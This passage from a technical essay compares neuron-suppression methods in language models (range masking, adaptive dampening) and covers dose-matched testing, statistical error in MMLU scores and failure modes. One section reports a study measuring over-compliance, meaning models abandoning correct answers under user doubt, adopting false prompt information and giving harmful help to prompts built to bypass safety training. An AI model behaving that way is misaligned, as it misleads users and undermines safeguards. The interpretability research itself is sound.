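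The ratio of target loss to side effects can also make a weak method look better than it is. If the target loss grows in proportion to the cut in activations and the side effects grow with its square, halving the cut doubles the ratio without improving the method. A fair comparison therefore requires both methods to remove the same amount of the target.

### Diluting the stronger method

We can compare a gentler method with range masking at roughly equal removal, without a new experiment, by estimating the effect of masking only a random share of the texts. Masking half of them, for example, would halve the average drops in target and auxiliary accuracy and very nearly halve the rise in perplexity. A gentler method should at least beat this baseline, which nobody would use in practice to remove a concept.

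The table shows, for each of Fereidouni and colleagues' datasets, the share of texts on which range masking would match adaptive dampening's target loss in Gemma. It also compares the side effects at that share.

| Dataset | Share of texts masked | Auxiliary loss: diluted masking / adaptive | Rise in perplexity: diluted masking / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 53% | 10.2 / 9.4 | 0.54 / 0.55 |
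| Parts of speech | 81% | 44.4 / 40.9 | 1.83 / 1.16 |
| Emotions | 77% | 6.8 / 6.4 | 0.60 / 0.43 |
| DBPedia-14 | 67% | 12.7 / 11.8 | 0.47 / 0.39 |
| Names | 68% | 8.4 / 8.1 | 1.34 / 1.05 |

On AG-News, adaptive dampening's lower perplexity comes entirely from removing less. On the other four datasets it keeps a perplexity advantage of 17% to 37%, and its auxiliary loss is slightly smaller on all five. The same calculation for DeepSeek's neurons gives a perplexity advantage of 16% to 47%, and the auxiliary loss is equal on parts of speech and smaller elsewhere.

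Since the two methods differ only in the new value they assign, this is fairly direct evidence that softness helps a little. But diluted masking is a weak baseline. A hard method weakened by zeroing fewer neurons or narrowing the window might do better than one switched on at random.

Some comparisons need no matching because one method removes more of the target and also does less harm elsewhere. When Haider and colleagues suppressed exclamation marks in Llama, whole-neuron masking lowered accuracy by 38 points on the target and by 59 on full stops and question marks. Range masking lowered accuracy by 42 and 18 points, and raised perplexity by 0.3, compared with 1.7 for whole-neuron masking. For the word "has", whole-neuron masking lowered accuracy by 33 points on the target and 36 on the other verbs, while range masking lowered it by 45 and 4. These results favour acting on fewer values,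 but they aren't evidence for softer suppression, because both methods are hard.

### A fair test

A proper comparison varies the strength of every method and measures the harm where removal is equal:

1. Split the examples into three sets. Use one to rank neurons and fit windows, one to choose settings, and one for the final results.
2. Run each method at many strengths, from almost no effect to the point where the model breaks down.
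3. Pick a few levels of target loss, such as a quarter, half and three-quarters of the starting accuracy. At each level, compare auxiliary accuracy, confidence, perplexity and capability scores, interpolating between settings where necessary.
4. Plot side effects against target loss over the whole range, because the curves may cross. One method may be best for a light reduction and another for near-complete removal.
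5. Repeat everything on random neurons from the same layer.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with different examples, including the choice of neurons.

In the second step, a graded edit is easy to weaken by mixing its output with the original activation. Doing this to zeroing turns it into scaling, since an equal mix of the original value and zero gives a retained fraction of 0.5. A hard method therefore has to be weakened by changing the number of neurons or the width of the window.

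Suau and colleagues came close to this design in their toxicity tests. They plotted toxicity against perplexity for growing numbers of neurons and repeated the random control with five sets of neurons. But random neurons are a weak control when the main method selects neurons by activation size, because zeroing a thousand random neurons removes less activation than zeroing the thousand most active ones. The control should match the main method in total activation removed as well as in the number of neurons.

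The final step goes further than Fereidouni and colleagues' reruns, which used the same data. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) retrained their neuron-selecting classifier with five random seeds, and the overlap between the selected sets averaged 0.467. This score is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number of distinct neurons across both, so two sets of equal size would share about 64% of their neurons. Some side effects that researchers attribute to a method may therefore depend on which neurons a particular run selected.

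### A dose-response study

A dose-response study changes one setting step by step and records the effect at each step. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran such a study on neurons associated with hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. They asked each model a set of general-knowledge questions, ten times each, and kept 1,000 that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then used a sparse classifier to pick out the MLP neurons, usually fewer than one in a thousand, whose contribution best predicted a wrong answer.

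They multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3, in six models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. This range covers zeroing, graded suppression and amplification. Factors above 1 are useful because amplifying a neuron that drives a behaviour should strengthen that behaviour, whereas general damage could weaken it whether activations are reduced or amplified.

The behaviour they measured was over-compliance, the tendency to go along with a user at the expense of truth or safety. Their four tests measured how often a model:

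- answered a question built on a false premise;
- adopted false information in the prompt;
- dropped a correct answer when the user doubted it;
- gave harmful help in response to a prompt designed to get past its safety training.

Compliance generally rose with the factor. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of the factor, zeroing the neurons' activations lowers compliance by only about three points, and tripling the activations raises it by about six.

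Some curves were uneven. In Gemma-3-4B, the rate of abandoning correct answers first rose with the factor and then fell. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification pushes the model's internal values outside their normal range. Chance may explain some of the smaller dips. The harmful-request test has 390 questions, so a rate near 50% has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 2.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the average effect of changing the factor by one.

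Gao and colleagues tested a range of scaling factors, but their study lacks two of the other things a comparison needs. They compared their neurons with random ones for detecting hallucinations but not for changing behaviour. They also don't report a capability score for each factor, although they chose their neurons partly so that suppressing them would preserve general-knowledge answers. Without these checks, lower compliance is hard to interpret, because a model also gives less help with harmful requests if it writes nonsense, and adopts less false information from its prompt if it reads the prompt badly.

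Vaddi and Vaddi added the random control and found no effect from scaling the selected neurons. They used factors of 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 3 on three models, with 200 new questions in each subject. In the subject the neurons came from, zeroing them changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points and tripling them changed it by 0.06. Neither change was statistically significant, and scaling random neurons had an effect of almost exactly zero. Six subjects and three models would give about 3,600 questions at each factor, enough to detect a three-point change.

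The two studies don't quite contradict each other. Gao and colleagues measured compliance, while Vaddi and Vaddi measured factual errors and reselected the neurons with a slightly different score. But Vaddi and Vaddi's result shows that a neuron can predict a behaviour well and still have no measurable influence on it. In that case, gentle and harsh methods both look harmless because suppressing the neuron has little effect.

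### Reading small changes in capability scores

Haider and colleagues' MMLU scores probably rest on only about 200 questions, too few to measure small changes. The standard error of a score p on n questions is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Llama's starting score of 53% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.5 points. The difference between two scores from separate sets of questions has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, or 5 points. The largest gain Haider and colleagues report is 3.5 points.

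The original and edited models probably answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise, and its error depends on how many answers changed. Suppose 21 of the 200 answers changed, 14 from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. That is a gain of 3.5 percentage points, but if each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 19% of the time.

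Haider and colleagues list 90 such changes across their tests of dampening and mean replacement, so a few gains of this size are likely even if no method improves anything. Constant dampening aimed at films produced both the largest gain in score, 3.5 points when applied inside the window, and the largest loss, 4.5 points when applied to every input.

Averages over the 14 encyclopedia categories are more informative:

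| Method | Average change in MMLU (points) | Equivalent out of 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Constant dampening, every input | −1.3 | −2.5 |
| Constant dampening, window | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Mean replacement, every input | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Mean replacement, window | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Adaptive dampening, window | +0.3 | +0.5 |

No method moved the average by more than three questions. Averaging the 14 tests helps less than it seems to, because they presumably all use the same questions. The scores can rule out a collapse in general knowledge, but they can't show an improvement or distinguish adaptive dampening from mean replacement.

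Detecting a real change of one percentage point takes far more questions. If 10% of answers change, the standard error is half a point with about 4,000 questions and below 0.3 points with the full MMLU test, which has about 14,000.

Accuracy on the target and auxiliary concepts has the same problem in small tests. Haider and colleagues' tests on pronouns, punctuation and verbs used 100 held-out passages per concept, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. Most of the gaps between whole-neuron and range masking on auxiliary concepts are larger than this, but many of the gaps in target loss are not.

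### Which tokens the edit changes

An accuracy score and a perplexity score can come from two different edits. When measuring accuracy, Fereidouni and colleagues changed activations only at the token where the model gives its label, and Haider and colleagues did much the same. Perplexity is calculated over all the tokens of a Wikipedia text, which has no label. Full masking could hardly have raised Gemma's perplexity by 17 if it had changed activations at only one token per text, so the perplexity tests presumably edited activations at most or all tokens.

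This matters most for methods with a window, because the window comes from activations at the label. In an ordinary article about business, the same neurons may have different values, and range masking would leave many of them unchanged. The low perplexity of window methods may therefore come with weak removal in running text. Suau and colleagues' toxicity tests avoid this problem because AurA scales activations at every token the model generates.

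A better test would suppress activations at every token and measure perplexity on two sets of text, one about the target concept and one about other topics. Successful removal should raise perplexity on the first set and leave it nearly unchanged on the second. For the auxiliary concepts, researchers should also check longer answers, since damage at each token can build up over a paragraph.

The choice of examples can also distort the results. For Llama, Haider and colleagues kept only examples that the unmodified model classified correctly. Suppose an edit makes 5% of the right answers wrong and corrects the same number of wrong ones. Overall accuracy would stay the same, but accuracy on the examples that started out right would fall by five points. This bias affects both hard and graded methods, but it grows with the number of answers an edit changes, so it favours the weaker method.

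### Common failures

The table lists some ways in which suppression can go wrong, including several that a standard accuracy test would miss.

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The target returns when the question is reworded | Target accuracy recovers with new wording, another format or another language | Include varied prompts when choosing neurons, and keep some wordings for the final test |
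| A probe (a small classifier trained on activations) still finds the target | A probe trained after the edit beats guessing in later layers | Suppress more neurons or earlier layers, or use a hard edit if the information must be gone |
| Means shift on new text | Fewer of the target's activations fall inside the window | Refit the means on text from the intended use, or widen the window |
| Outputs jump at the window's edge | Two nearly identical texts get very different answers | Let the retained fraction rise to 1 at the edges |
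| Too many neurons dampened at once | Perplexity climbs steeply while the target score stalls or gets worse | Suppress fewer neurons, or weaken the cut on the poorest detectors |

Rewording a prompt can show that a model still uses its knowledge of a topic it failed to name in another format. If it does, the suppression has failed for almost any practical purpose. A probe may detect a concept in the activations even when the model never expresses it. This is likely after constant scaling, which removes no information, and it matters more for hazardous knowledge than for toxic language.

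Graded suppression weakens sooner than range masking when the target's mean activation shifts. The table shows the average fraction of the target's activation that remains as its mean moves away from the centre of a window of ±2.5 standard deviations. It assumes normally distributed activations and the setting of 0.5 that Haider and colleagues use for adaptive dampening.

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Range masking keeps | Adaptive dampening keeps |
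|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 16% |
| 1 | 7% | 26% |
| 2 | 31% | 52% |

A shift in the target's mean activation is easy to check for without a full test. About 99% of the target's activations should fall inside the window. If only 93% do on new text, the mean may have moved by one standard deviation.

The closest evidence on how well a selection works on new text comes from Vaddi and Vaddi, although they studied classifiers instead of windows. They trained classifiers on neuron activations in six domains, including general knowledge, law, finance and computer code. Across five models, the classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 in their own domain and 0.563 in the others. One classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so activity associated with errors in code was associated with correct answers to moral questions. Suppressing such neurons outside their own domain could therefore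 increase errors instead of reducing them.

Gao and colleagues' classifiers transferred better. After training on general knowledge, they were 66% to 76% accurate on biomedical questions. Both tasks ask for a short factual answer, whereas Vaddi and Vaddi's domains also differ in the type of task, from judging the tone of financial news to finding flaws in code. The change of task may therefore explain as much of the failure as the change of subject.

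Jumps at the edge of the suppressed range probably affect auxiliary concepts more than the target. Haider and colleagues suppress about 920 neurons in one layer of Llama. If activations are normally distributed, about six of these neurons would be within a tenth of a standard deviation of an edge on a typical target text. For an auxiliary concept whose mean is two standard deviations from the target's, the number would be about 65. A small change in wording could switch many of those neurons between suppressed and untouched. Average accuracy might not reveal this, but comparing the model's answers to pairs of nearly identical texts would.
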